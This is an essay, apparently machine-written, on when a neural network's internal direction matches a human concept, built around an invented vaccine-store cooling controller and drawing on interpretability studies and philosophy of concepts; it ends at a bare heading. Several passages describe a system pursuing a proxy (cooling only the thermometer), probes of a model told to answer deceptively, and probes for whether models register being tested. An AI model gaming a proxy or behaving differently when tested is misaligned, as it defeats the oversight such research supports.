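# When a Machine's Concept and a Human's Concept Are the Same

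## What a concept is, in people and in neural networks

A concept is a reusable element of thought that applies to some things and not to others. Philosophers write concepts such as COLD, TRIANGLE and DOG in capitals to distinguish them from words. Many researchers think that neural networks, the trained programs behind current AI systems, have something like human concepts. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain, in human terms, what these networks are doing. Its researchers often find a pattern of numbers inside a network that rises and falls with some feature of the input, and name the pattern after a human concept. By using that name, they claim that something in the machine matches something in a human head. Philosophers have argued for more than a century about when two people share a concept. The same question now arises between people and machines, partly because developers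 hope to learn an AI system's goals from its inner workings.

In an invented example, a neural network controls the cooling in a vaccine store, which must stay at or below 8 °C. The network receives readings from a thermometer, a door sensor and a weather forecast. Once a month an inspector checks the records and accepts or rejects the stock. Researchers study the numbers that the network computes and find a pattern (called a direction in its activations) that is high when the store is fine and low when it is too warm. They label it COLD ENOUGH.

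That pattern might stand for the temperature being at or below 8 °C, for the thermometer reading 8 °C or less, or for the records being ones an inspector would accept. On an ordinary day these are either all true or all false, so the researchers' data would look the same whichever one the pattern stood for. They can differ when the thermometer sticks at 5 °C, or when the inspector accepts an hour at 9 °C. The difference matters a great deal if the network is trying to bring about whatever the pattern stands for, since a system that aims at a low reading could succeed by cooling only the thermometer. We need to say what would make the label correct before we can judge whether it is.

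### Finding a pattern inside a network

A neural network is a chain of arithmetic steps. The input is a list of numbers. The first layer multiplies and adds them to produce a new list, each later layer does the same to the list before it, and the last layer produces the output, which here is how hard the compressor runs. An activation is the list of numbers at one layer while the network processes one input. Real layers hold thousands of numbers, but suppose the store's network has a layer with only three, and that its activation is (3, 1, 2) on a morning when the store is at 5 °C and (1, 4, −1) on an afternoon when it is at 11 °C.

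An activation with three numbers is a point in ordinary space. A direction is a line through that space along which some piece of information varies. Suppose the researchers' direction is (0.6, 0, 0.8). We find how far along it an activation lies by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products. The cold morning scores 0.6 × 3 + 0 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4, and the warm afternoon scores 0.6 × 1 + 0 × 4 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.2.

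Researchers look for a line rather than a single number in the list because single numbers often respond to several unrelated things at once, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They treat the idea that concepts lie along straight lines as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. They also warn that finding one direction for a concept does not show that the network encodes the concept only there.

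Researchers usually find such directions with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from activations. They collect thousands of activations, label each one "cold enough" or "too warm", and train the classifier to find the direction and cut-off (say 1.6) that best separate the two groups. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes a probe as an auxiliary model that investigators train after freezing the network, which works without it. A successful probe therefore shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether the network uses it. A second problem in the vaccine store is that the labels most likely come from the thermometer.

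To test whether a direction affects a network's behavior, researchers carry out an intervention, changing an activation while the network runs and observing what follows. Adding 3.6 times the direction to the afternoon's activation turns (1, 4, −1) into (3.16, 4, 1.88), which scores 3.4, the same as the morning's activation. If the network now reduces the cooling in a store at 11 °C, the direction helps control the cooling.

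The best-known real case that combines the two tools involves the board game Othello. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes how Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the game and then trained probes to read off which tile lay on which square. When they altered an activation so that a black tile on square e4 became a white one, the network's moves changed to suit a white tile. Similar probes fail on an untrained network with random numbers, so the information came from training. However, researchers can decode the squares as "mine" and "theirs" as well as "black" and "white", and a black tile that is "mine" on one turn is "theirs" on the next.

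### Representations, abilities and senses

The network and the people who label it are supposed to share a concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) sorts the main views of what a concept is into three groups.

Most cognitive scientists take concepts to be mental representations, physical items in the brain that stand for things and combine into thoughts, rather as words do. The belief that Dave is taller than Cathy, for example, is built out of DAVE, TALLER and CATHY. On this view, the label is right if the direction is the same sort of item as the engineer's COLD ENOUGH. The German logician Gottlob Frege thought that people could not share such items, because mine are in my head and yours are in yours. Margolis and Laurence (2007), in *The Ontology of Concepts*, reply that he confused tokens with types. When two people say "snow is white", they make two separate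 noises, but both are tokens, or individual instances, of one sentence type. Tokens of COLD ENOUGH in two heads can likewise belong to one type.

This answers Frege, but it doesn't settle what makes two tokens belong to the same type. Margolis and Laurence point out that people can sort the same tokens in more than one way. For example, English "cat" and French "chat" have the same meaning but different spellings, while the "bank" of a river and the "bank" that holds money have the same spelling but different meanings. Aydede's *On the Type/Token Relation of Mental Representations* (2000) examines the options for sorting tokens in different people's minds and finds problems with all of them.

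- Sameness of physical make-up is very unlikely to hold even between two human brains. Between a brain and a computer chip it is hopeless.
- Sameness of what the tokens refer to is too coarse. People who believe that Superman is nearby tend to feel safer, and people who believe that Clark Kent is nearby do not, although Superman is Clark Kent.
- Sameness of causal role inside the head (what sets the token off, and what it sets off in turn) does separate SUPERMAN from CLARK KENT. But it separates people from one another too, since no one has managed to specify a role that different people share.

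Aydede also considers a proposal by the philosopher Jerry Fodor that two tokens have the same type if the machine that holds them would treat them alike in every process it can run. This is a good test within one machine, but using it across two machines assumes that both run the same program, and an engineer and a refrigeration controller don't. Aydede ends without a working account, but he thinks there must be one, because people successfully explain each other's behaviour by the beliefs they share.

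On the abilities view, having the concept CAT means being able to tell cats from other things and draw certain inferences about them, with no inner items required. Räz (2022), in *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?*, adopts a version of this view for neural networks because it requires neither mental states nor consciousness. The label COLD ENOUGH would then be right if the network could, as people can, tell the cold-enough moments from the rest and conclude from one of them that the stock is still good. The view leaves open how much of this the network must be able to do. Räz adds that researchers mostly specify concepts by examples, and that examples leave the meaning unsettled. An image patch that contains a plane also contains a tube with wings, so it could be an example of either concept.

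Philosophers in Frege's tradition identify concepts with senses, the meanings of words, which exist outside anyone's mind. This easily explains how people can share a concept, since they can all grasp the same sense. Critics complain that "grasping" is only a metaphor. Senses are also abstract and cause nothing, so no measurement of a network could detect one directly. A researcher would have to say which measurable facts count as evidence that the network has grasped a sense.

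The defenders of these views regard their dispute as a real one about how to study the mind. It matters less for the vaccine store than one might expect, because after settling it we would still have to say which facts about the network and the engineer make their concepts match.

### What a concept applies to, and how it presents it

The extension of a concept is everything it actually applies to. The extension of PLANET OF THE SUN is eight bodies, from Mercury to Neptune. The extension of COLD ENOUGH, as the engineer means it, is every moment when the store is at or below 8 °C.

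Two concepts can pick out the same thing and still differ. Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, gives the example of the ancient Babylonian astronomers, who had one concept for the star that shines in the morning and another for the star that shines in the evening, and did not realise that both were Venus. The concepts differed in their mode of presentation, the way a thing or property is thought of. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke turned this into a test, by which two concepts are distinct if swapping one for the other can turn an uninformative thought into an informative one. For example, it is uninformative to think that the morning star is the morning star, but swapping in the other concept gives the thought that the morning star is the evening star, which was a discovery.

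Listing the occasions on which the researchers' direction goes high does not fix its extension, and Shea shows why. To say that someone "picks out" certain things with a concept may mean that the concept refers to them, or only that the person sorts them under it, and people often sort wrongly. A patient who thinks that arthritis can occur in muscles still has a concept that refers to a disease of the joints. Suppose the vaccine store warms to 11 °C while its thermometer sticks at 5 °C, and the direction stays high. The network has made a mistake if the direction stands for the temperature, but not if it stands for the reading. The numbers are the same in both cases, so we need an account of what the direction stands for before we can call them an error.

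### The same, or only similar

Onofri (2017), in *The Publicity of Thought*, describes a problem for any standard of sameness. Under a strict standard, two thoughts are the same only if a thinker would infer exactly the same things from them and infer them from exactly the same things. This correctly separates the astronomer's thoughts about the morning star and the evening star, but it also means that two people hardly ever share a thought, because their other beliefs about the heavens differ somewhere. A standard loose enough for people to share thoughts might not distinguish the astronomer's two thoughts. Onofri believes that a standard based on the relations between thoughts can keep the astronomer's thoughts apart and still let people share thoughts. Without such an alternative, the strict standard would make COLD ENOUGH the wrong label for any network, and for the engineer's colleague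 too.

Instead of requiring two concepts to be identical, we could require only that they be similar, which is a matter of degree. Fodor and Lepore (1999) report in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* that this approach was popular in both philosophy and cognitive science, but they dispute it. For goals, at least, even a high degree of similarity may not be enough. Suppose the store's thermometer is wrong for one hour in a year. "The store is at or below 8 °C" and "the thermometer reads 8 °C or less" then agree for 8,759 of 8,760 hours, or 99.99% of the time, but the vaccines spoil in the remaining hour. Things are also similar only in some respect, and choosing that respect is most of the difficulty.

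Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, would start by assuming that human and machine concepts differ. They discuss the "sentiment neuron", a single number in an OpenAI network that tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. They would rename it "sentiment" with a subscript M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in unknown ways. Researchers like finding human-looking things in networks, and a familiar word encourages them. Barez and colleagues define a concept so that it need not have a human description. The direction in the vaccine store example might track something like "the compressor can coast for the next hour", which no one has needed a word for.

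### Why a goal needs a standard of match

Knowing which concepts are active in a system is not enough to know its goals. Chalmers points out that KILL and HUMANS would be active both in a system that represented "kill humans" and in one that represented "don't kill humans". Researchers also need to know the system's attitude to what it represents, such as whether the vaccine network registers that the store is cold enough or aims to make it so. Chalmers allows that even a thermostat may have goals in a thin sense, so researchers can ask about a machine's goals without first settling whether it has a mind. But any statement of a goal in words uses concepts, and if COLD ENOUGH is the wrong one, the statement is wrong even if researchers have identified the attitude correctly.

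Some attempts at reading goals have gone very well. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) count a state as a goal if the system commits to it before acting, can achieve it by different means and maintains it while acting. They found 122 small components of a language model whose combined output encodes the next step of a programming task, and had the same model describe that output in words, such as "I'm checking if a word is a palindrome". Three tokens (short pieces of text) before the model began writing the code for the step, more than 90% of the descriptions were faithful, according to another language model that compared each one with the code that followed. This is a fair test for palindromes, since the code shows plainly what the step was for. But it can't distinguish between two descriptions that lead to the same code, just as watching the cooling on almost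 any day of the year wouldn't show whether the goal was a cold store or a low thermometer reading.

Choosing between rival descriptions requires a criterion of sameness, and there are three main ones. Extensional agreement requires the network's state and the human concept to apply to the same things. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) includes a simple measure of this, the probability P(f(x) = c(x)) that the neuron f and the concept c give the same value for an input x. Sameness of inferential role requires the network to apply its concept on the same grounds as a person and to draw the same conclusions from it. Sameness of causal role requires the two states to have the same causes and effects. Researchers test this by running a network on one input while replacing part of its activation with the value from another input.

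Suppose two researchers use the same probe, and one reports that the network aims at a cold store while the other reports that it aims at a low reading. Until they agree on one of these criteria, they can't tell which of them is wrong, and the owner of the vaccines has no reason to rely on either. Many researchers already use one of the criteria without arguing for it when they say that a neuron represents a concept if its activation successfully classifies the concept's instances.

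## Extensional agreement: applying to the same things

A network's state and a human concept agree extensionally when they apply to the same things. This is the easiest of the three criteria to measure. How strict it is depends on which things we count.

- They may agree on a sample, meaning every case that the researchers tested. For the vaccine store, this might be 3,000 moments from the records.
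- They may agree on all actual cases, including the ones nobody tested. Concepts that do this are coextensive.
- They may agree on all possible cases, including ones that never happen, such as a technician leaving an ice pack against the thermometer. Concepts that do this are necessarily coextensive.

If two concepts agree on all possible cases, they agree on all actual cases, and therefore on any sample. The reverse doesn't hold, and researchers only ever observe a sample. Even agreement on all possible cases may not make two concepts the same, since TRIANGULAR and TRILATERAL seem to be different concepts although no figure could have one property without the other.

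### Scoring a match

The usual test compares two functions of an input x. The first, f(x), is the activation of a unit, which may be a single neuron or a direction. The second, c(x), is 1 if the concept applies to x and 0 if it doesn't, usually according to a label from a person or another AI model. Researchers choose a cut-off that turns f into 1 or 0 as well, then estimate P(f(x) = c(x)) as the share of test inputs on which the two functions agree. They repeat this for every concept on a list and name the unit after the concept with the highest score. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng describe this procedure as machine learning in reverse, because it starts from part of a network and looks for a label, whereas training starts from human labels and looks for a network that fits them.

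The score depends heavily on which inputs go into the test, especially when the concept is rare. Yan and colleagues simulated two units, each of which is on for 5% of inputs. Their numbers give the following results:

| | Common concept | Rare concept |
|---|---|---|
| How often the concept applies | 5% | 0.1% |
| Agreement, P(f(x) = c(x)) | 96% | 95% |
| How often the concept applies when the unit is on | 60% | 1.8% |
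| How often the unit is on when the concept applies | 60% | 90% |

The two agreement scores are almost the same, but the second unit is nearly always wrong when it comes on. A broken unit that never comes on would agree with the rare concept 99.9% of the time. Likewise, if the vaccine store is too warm for one hour in a thousand, a direction that is always high will agree with COLD ENOUGH 99.9% of the time. Intersection over union is a stricter score that avoids this problem. It divides the number of cases where the unit is on and the concept applies by the number where at least one of these is true, which gives 43% for the common concept and 1.8% for the rare one.

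No choice of score helps if the test inputs don't separate the two concepts. Yan and colleagues imagine a chest X-ray model with a neuron that is thought to detect cloudy patches in the lung but actually responds to one hospital's markings on its images. If most of the pneumonia patients in the test set came from that hospital, the neuron would still score well as a detector of cloudy patches. Freiesleben (2023) gives a simpler example in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*. If basketballs are the only orange things among the examples, a direction that researchers label BASKETBALL may stand for ORANGE.

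Freiesleben's main complaint is that machine learning researchers rarely define what they mean by saying that a network "represents" a human concept, so they offer anecdotes instead of falsifiable hypotheses. His main target is network dissection, a method that compares the part of an image where a unit is most active with the part that a person has marked as, say, an airplane. Its inventors counted a unit as a detector for a concept if the overlap between the two regions, measured as intersection over union, was above 4%. Even the best examples they showed reached only 30%, and in one network as many as 37 units counted as airplane detectors.

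Freiesleben would require two things before anyone uses the word. The unit must be active when the concept applies, and removing or altering the unit must remove or alter the concept's role in the network's predictions. When the inventors of network dissection later removed units, the network's accuracy on the classes concerned fell by only about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. He accepts that networks may learn human concepts and spread them over many units, so his evidence counts more against single neurons than against directions. But his first requirement is extensional agreement and his second is causal, and a direction can meet either without the other.

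### What 3,000 agreements show

Suppose the researchers draw 3,000 moments at random from the vaccine store's records, and the direction agrees with COLD ENOUGH on every one. If the two disagree on a fraction p of all moments, the chance of drawing 3,000 without a disagreement is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.001, so the 95% upper limit on the disagreement rate is about 0.1%.

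Suppose that the direction really stands for the thermometer reading, and that the thermometer reads low in a warm store in 1 moment out of 100,000. The chance that the sample contains at least one of these moments is 1 − 0.99999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 3%. In the other 97% of samples, the direction would agree perfectly with both COLD ENOUGH and LOW READING. The researchers would need about 300,000 moments for a 95% chance of catching a failure, which would take 34 years at one moment an hour.

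The 0.1% limit also covers only cases like the ones sampled. A limit based on records from one winter doesn't apply to a heatwave, or to a store in another country with a different make of thermometer. The limit is less reassuring for a system that acts than for one that only watches, because a system's actions can make a rare disagreement common.

Yan and colleagues prove a more general guarantee that covers a whole list of candidate concepts at once. If the list contains |C| concepts and the test set contains n inputs, then with probability 1 − δ every measured agreement score lies within √(ln(2|C|/δ) / 2n) of the true one. With 1,000 concepts, 3,000 inputs and δ = 0.05, this margin is 0.042, or about four percentage points. So the true agreement of the concept that scores highest on the test set is at most about eight points below that of the best concept on the list. This guarantee is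 much looser than the 0.1% limit because it holds for all 1,000 concepts together and for any level of agreement.

The proof assumes that the list is finite and that the researchers draw the test inputs independently from the population they care about. The list is a weak point. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, applies to it the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument that the best explanation from a limited set may be false because the true one may not be in the set. If LOW READING isn't on the list, the researchers can easily choose COLD ENOUGH instead.

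Yan and colleagues also measure how stable a label is. They draw 100 new test sets from the original one, allowing repeats, and search for the best label on each. They report the smallest group of labels that includes the best label from at least 95 of these searches. When they applied this to an image classifier, one labelling method gave fairly stable and concrete labels, and another gave more varied and abstract ones, including "fostering" and "bibliographic".

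They can put a lower limit on the probability that the group contains the best-fitting concept, but only if that concept is on the list and beats every rival by a fixed margin. In the vaccine store, the margin between LOW READING and COLD ENOUGH is 0.00001. With a margin that small and 3,000 inputs, the upper limit on the chance of choosing the wrong label is above 100%, which is uninformative. Resampling doesn't help, because a test set without a stuck thermometer can only produce new test sets without one.

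### Hearts, kidneys, grue and quus

A larger sample would eventually separate COLD ENOUGH from LOW READING, but even a complete survey of the world would not separate some pairs of concepts. Quine's *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951) points out that "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may apply to exactly the same creatures and still differ in meaning. Suppose a network that sorts animal scans has a direction that is high for exactly the creatures with hearts. If these are also exactly the creatures with kidneys, the direction fits both labels equally well on every animal that will ever live. Extensional agreement over actual cases would count the two concepts as one, but they are different, since a student can know that frogs have hearts and wonder whether they have kidneys.

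Researchers can create some of the possible cases that separate them. They could edit a scan to remove the kidneys and see whether activation along the direction stays high. In the vaccine store, an engineer could warm the room to 11 °C while holding the thermometer at 5 °C, and an hour of this could reveal a difference that ten years of records might not show. Räz similarly recommends using synthetic data in which researchers control and label the intermediate concepts. The method works well for any rival concept that someone has thought of.

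But requiring agreement on every possible case is too strict. The engineer also relies on thermometers, and a stuck one would fool her, so her judgements don't match the temperature in every possible case. We would say she made a mistake, not that she lacks the concept COLD ENOUGH, and calling it a mistake again presupposes an account of what her concept stands for.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that the same problem arises even for ordinary concepts like green. He defined a thing as "grue" if someone examines it before a future time t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Let t be the start of 2030. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two predict different colours for an emerald first examined in 2031.

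The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains why Goodman rejected the objection that GRUE is defective because its definition mentions a date. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before t, and otherwise green. Someone who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention the date to define "green", which is grue if examined before t and otherwise bleen. Neither language has a formal advantage.

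In his 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein, Saul Kripke imagines a person who has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, the person answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" the person has always meant "quus", a function that gives the same result as plus when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise, so the answer should have been 5. All the person's earlier answers fit both functions.

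The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) stresses that the sceptic grants perfect access to the facts about the person's past behaviour and mind, and still asks which of these facts makes it true that the person meant plus. What the person would answer in future doesn't settle the question. Some numbers are too long for anyone to add in a lifetime, and the sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for those numbers. People also make systematic mistakes. Someone who forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19, and her answers alone don't show whether she is making mistakes in addition or correctly computing a different function.

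Interpretability researchers are in nearly the position the sceptic describes. They can record every number in a network and run it on any input they like, but they must still say which function or concept the numbers represent.

Counting shows that this problem is general. If 20 cases remain outside the sample, and a concept may or may not apply to each, then 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, different extensions agree with everything the researchers have seen. Every further untested case doubles the number. The philosopher David Lewis held that each of these extensions corresponds to a real property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction* explains that, on his view, for any set of actual and possible objects there is the property of belonging to that set. A finite test can keep ruling out candidates, but it can never narrow them to one.

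### Whether simplicity can decide

In practice nobody worries that a network has learned GRUE. Goodman explained our preference for "green" by saying that it is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it, or words with the same extension, in many more past predictions. This describes human practice well, but it is less helpful for a network that has had no part in that practice, such as the vaccine store's controller, which has received only numbers from sensors. A language model trained on human writing has presumably picked up our habits with "green".

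Lewis answered that some properties are more natural than others, meaning that the things that have them really resemble each other, whatever anyone's habits are. He thought that when two interpretations fit the facts equally well, the more natural one is correct. Green things are alike in a way that grue things aren't. Lewis called quadding "worse by a disjunction", and its instances aren't alike in the way that instances of adding are.

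Paul Boghossian objects that he sees no single notion of naturalness that would cover both physical properties and mathematical functions. Others object that people know what they mean by "plus" without inferring it from facts about simplicity. I think the second objection matters less for networks, because researchers study a network from outside and have to infer what its states stand for anyway.

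Naturalness also comes in degrees, and many human concepts are low on the scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* lists being a cappuccino as less natural than being made entirely of carbon dioxide.

For the vaccine store, the larger difficulty is that "the store is at or below 8 °C" and "the thermometer reads 8 °C or less" are both short, ordinary concepts, without the odd clauses about dates or large numbers found in GRUE and QUUS. If anything, the concept based on the reading is simpler for the network, which receives the reading directly but would have to work out the temperature. A preference for simple concepts therefore rules out GRUE and QUUS but leaves these two, and mistaking one for the other could spoil the vaccines.

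### Information that the network does not use

When a direction comes from a probe, researchers use the probe's accuracy as evidence that the direction matches the human concept. But a probe can also be accurate because it has learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, showed this with ELMo, an early language model. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from its activations, choosing among 45 tags. They then built a control task by assigning each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

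A probe that was itself a small neural network scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the random one, while a simple linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity, and it was 4.5 points for the first probe and 26 for the second. The probes did about equally well on the real task, but the first could learn almost anything from the activations, so its success was weak evidence about the activations themselves. In 2026, Barez and colleagues still present control tasks, like the random one here, as a baseline for probes.

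Even a selective probe can read information that the network ignores. In many current networks, each layer adds its results to a running list of numbers that all later layers receive, so information can be readable long after the network last uses it, or before it first does. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) examined a language model's estimate of how expert its conversation partner was. A probe read the estimate best at layer 8, but changing it there had no effect on the output. Changes began to affect the output only near layer 36. The study covered one model and 28 base conversations, so the layer numbers may not carry over to other networks.

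Probes can also err in the other direction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) covers image networks that count objects. In the last layer, a probe read the count accurately from the image patches containing the objects, but those patches no longer influenced the answer. In the middle layers, the patches did influence the answer, but the probe read the count from them poorly.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared what a truth probe detects with what affects a model's answers. They told Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, and used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to split its activations into 16,384 simpler components. They ranked the components by how closely each lined up with the probe's direction, and again by how strongly the model's answer responded to each. Only 12 components were in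 the top 100 of both rankings.

They then removed components and counted how many answers flipped. Removing components from both lists flipped 13% to 27% of answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing components that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, compared with 1% for random components, even though it shifted the probe's reading the most. The probe's direction had some connection to the model's answers, but it mostly picked up information that the answers hardly depended on.

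### One concept, many directions

A probe also depends on the examples used to build it. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied probes for whether a language model registers that someone is testing it. Researchers build these by taking the difference between the model's average activations on prompts that announce a test and on prompts that look like ordinary use. Noël wrote six versions of each framing, combined them into 36 pairs, and used the same task text in every one.

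Two directions built from the same pair of framings on different halves of the tasks were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995 (1 means they point the same way). Two directions from different pairs had a similarity of only 0.37, or an angle of about 68°. Across four models of different sizes, the correlation between model size and the probe's score ranged from −0.988 to +0.939 depending on the framing. Two earlier studies had disagreed about whether the score rises or falls as models grow, and Noël could reproduce both results by changing the prompt. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variation in the score.

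Noël also adapted Hewitt and Liang's control, scrambling the labels so that the directions carried no information about testing. These directions still reached between 70% and 116% of the scores that one of the earlier studies had published. Part of the reason is that the test prompts are worded differently from the ordinary ones, so a classifier that only counted words could tell the two groups apart almost perfectly.

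The main analysis covers only four models from one family, though two other families showed the same overall pattern with different numbers. The result leaves open whether models register that they are being tested, since it concerns only the instrument. But it means that a score for P(f(x) = c(x)) is incomplete until researchers say how they found f. If one team builds its COLD ENOUGH direction from winter records and another uses summer records, both directions may score high but be far apart. The teams would need to compare them before claiming that either one is the network's concept.

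## Inferential role: supporting the same conclusions

The concepts CREATURE WITH A HEART and CREATURE WITH A KIDNEY may apply to exactly the same animals, but a vet who learns that an animal has a heart will expect a pulse, while one who learns that it has a kidney will expect urine. A concept's inferential role is what a thinker takes as grounds for applying it and what the thinker concludes from applying it. If concepts must have the same inferential role to be the same, these two are different even if they apply to the same animals.

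### Grounds, conclusions and norms

The idea goes back to Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that the meaning of a word is its use. The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars built the first systematic theory on it, focusing on use in inference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* gives the example of "brother". Someone who understands the word is prepared to go from "x is a male sibling" to "x is a brother", and from "x is a brother" to "x has parents".

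Philosophers in this tradition think that responding to things in the right way is not enough for having a concept. A thermostat responds differently to warm and cold rooms, but few people would credit it with the concept WARM. To have the concept RED, a person must also know that red things are coloured and that they are not blue. By this standard, a direction that goes high whenever the vaccine store is cold shows only that the network responds to temperature, as a thermostat does. To show that the network has the concept COLD, researchers would also have to find out what it does with the information.

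Theorists disagree about which steps count toward inferential role. Some count only steps from one thought to another. Others add what Sellars called language-entry moves, such as going from seeing rain to saying that it is raining, and language-departure moves, such as going from saying so to fetching an umbrella. Those who include these moves usually speak of conceptual role. Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, defines it as a representation's role in perception, thought and decision-making, including the effects it would have had in other circumstances. He excludes effects unrelated to meaning, such as any benefit that happy thoughts may bring to the immune system. We need the broader definition for the vaccine store's controller, because its grounds are sensor readings and its conclusions are compressor settings, so it would hardly have a role if we counted only steps from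 thought to thought.

Block and the philosopher Gilbert Harman hold that a concept's role consists of what a thinker is disposed to infer, while Robert Brandom holds that it consists of what a thinker should or may infer. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) explains Brandom's notion of material inference, which reflects people's actual practices and social norms rather than formal logic. An example is the inference from "the door has been open all night" to "the store has warmed up".

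Dispositions include dispositions to make mistakes, so if someone regularly mistakes coyotes for dogs, calling coyotes "dogs" seems to become part of her concept DOG, as Block notes. Brandom's norms would exclude the mistake, but we would then have to decide which norms apply to a cooling controller. Its engineers may have wanted it to register the temperature, but that does not show what it learned.

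### A small role for COLD ENOUGH

A full role would be enormous, but four inferences are enough to show how it works. The engineer accepts these two grounds for applying COLD ENOUGH:

- The thermometer reads 5 °C, and she has just checked that it works.
- The thermometer has broken and reads 12 °C, but the store was at 4 °C ten minutes ago, and since then the door has been shut and the compressor running.

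She draws these two conclusions from it:

- Warmth is not spoiling the vaccines at the moment.
- Nobody needs to move the vaccines to another store.

LOW READING, the concept of the thermometer reading 8 °C or less, has a different role. A working thermometer reading 5 °C is a ground for applying it, but a broken one reading 12 °C isn't, whatever the temperature of the store. She would usually draw the same two conclusions from LOW READING as from COLD ENOUGH. If she learned that the thermometer had stuck, she would stop drawing them from LOW READING but keep drawing them from COLD ENOUGH.

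We can therefore tell these concepts apart by their inferential roles without waiting for a rare failure, because we can ask a thinker what would follow if the thermometer stuck.

### The argument that nobody shares a concept

The best-known objection is that inferential role separates concepts far too well. Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore made this argument in their 1992 book *Holism*. Holism here is the view that the content of a thought depends on all of the thinker's other thoughts. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

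1. A concept is the concept it is because of its inferential role.
2. If only some inferences belonged to that role, there would have to be a principled difference between inferences that hold because of meaning (from "bachelor" to "unmarried") and inferences that hold because of how the world is (from "bachelor" to "dislikes commitment").
3. There is no principled difference of this kind.
4. So every inference that a thinker makes with a concept belongs to its role.
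5. What people infer depends on what else they believe, and no two people believe all the same things.
6. So no two people share a concept.

Suppose the engineer thinks the back shelf freezes whenever the compressor runs for an hour, and her colleague doesn't. They will draw different conclusions from "the store is cold enough", so by this argument they have different concepts.

The conclusion also causes trouble within a single mind. Block (1996), in *Holism, Mental and Semantic*, considers someone who believes that the sculptor Bernini stole the lead from the Pantheon and later changes her mind. Her inferences change with her belief, so on this view the sentence she now rejects doesn't mean what it meant when she accepted it, and it is hard to see how she changed her mind about anything. Fodor and Lepore regard these results as absurd, and conclude that inferential role is not what makes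 a concept the concept it is.

The third premise comes from Quine, who argued that people could revise any statement in light of new evidence, so no statement is true by meaning alone. Defenders of inferential role reply that rejecting truth by meaning altogether creates a serious problem for every theory of meaning. "All bachelors are unmarried men" becomes a truth of logic if we replace "bachelors" with its synonym "unmarried men". If there is no fact about whether the sentence is true by meaning, there seems to be no fact about whether the two expressions are synonyms.

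The step from the third premise to the fourth is also invalid. As Block points out, there is no principled line between bald men and men with hair, but nobody concludes that every man is bald. Likewise, some inferences may clearly belong to a concept's role and others clearly not, with unclear cases in between. Even so, he thinks the argument raises a real problem, because someone still has to say how to pick out the inferences that count.

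He also suggests a way for psychology to manage without shared concepts. Fodor and Lepore worry about laws such as "the belief that one is in immediate danger releases adrenalin", since under holism your belief and mine are never quite the same. Block replies that a law can cover all contents without naming any. For example, for any goal g and action a, someone who wants g and believes that a is required for g will try to do a. This law would apply to the vaccine store's network whatever its concepts were. But the owner of the vaccines wants to know what g is, and she can't learn that from a law that covers every goal.

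### Counting only some inferences

Christopher Peacocke holds that each concept has a possession condition, which states what a thinker must do to have it. To have AND, a thinker must find it "primitively compelling" to infer "p and q" from p and q separately, and to infer either one from "p and q". This means roughly that the inferences seem right without any further reason. Two people who disagree about everything else can both meet this condition and so share AND.

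This works very well for AND but is much harder to apply to COLD ENOUGH. The condition can't require someone to find the inference from a thermometer reading compelling, because a person who had never heard of thermometers could still have the concept. It also can't require the inference to the conclusion that warmth isn't spoiling the vaccines, because someone could understand "at or below 8 °C" while wrongly believing that this vaccine must stay frozen. The remaining inference, from "the store is at or below 8 °C" to "the store is cold enough", is surely compelling, but relying on it raises the same problem for the concept TEMPERATURE, which the network can apply only on the basis of the thermometer and the weather forecast.

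The philosopher Paul Horwich would instead count only the regularities in a thinker's use of a concept that explain all the others. This may suit networks better, because researchers can sometimes trace one step in a network's processing back to an earlier one. But they would have to understand most of the network's use of the concept before they could say which regularities explained the others.

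A more general objection applies to any theory that requires a thinker to make the inferences associated with a concept. The philosopher Michael Dummett described the role of "Boche", an old slur for Germans, as a pair of inferences, from "x is German" to "x is Boche" and from "x is Boche" to "x is cruel". Timothy Williamson objects that most people refuse to make either inference but understand the word, which is why it offends them. So people can know a concept's role without adopting it, and a language model trained on human writing may do the same with many human concepts.

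### Counting similar roles as the same

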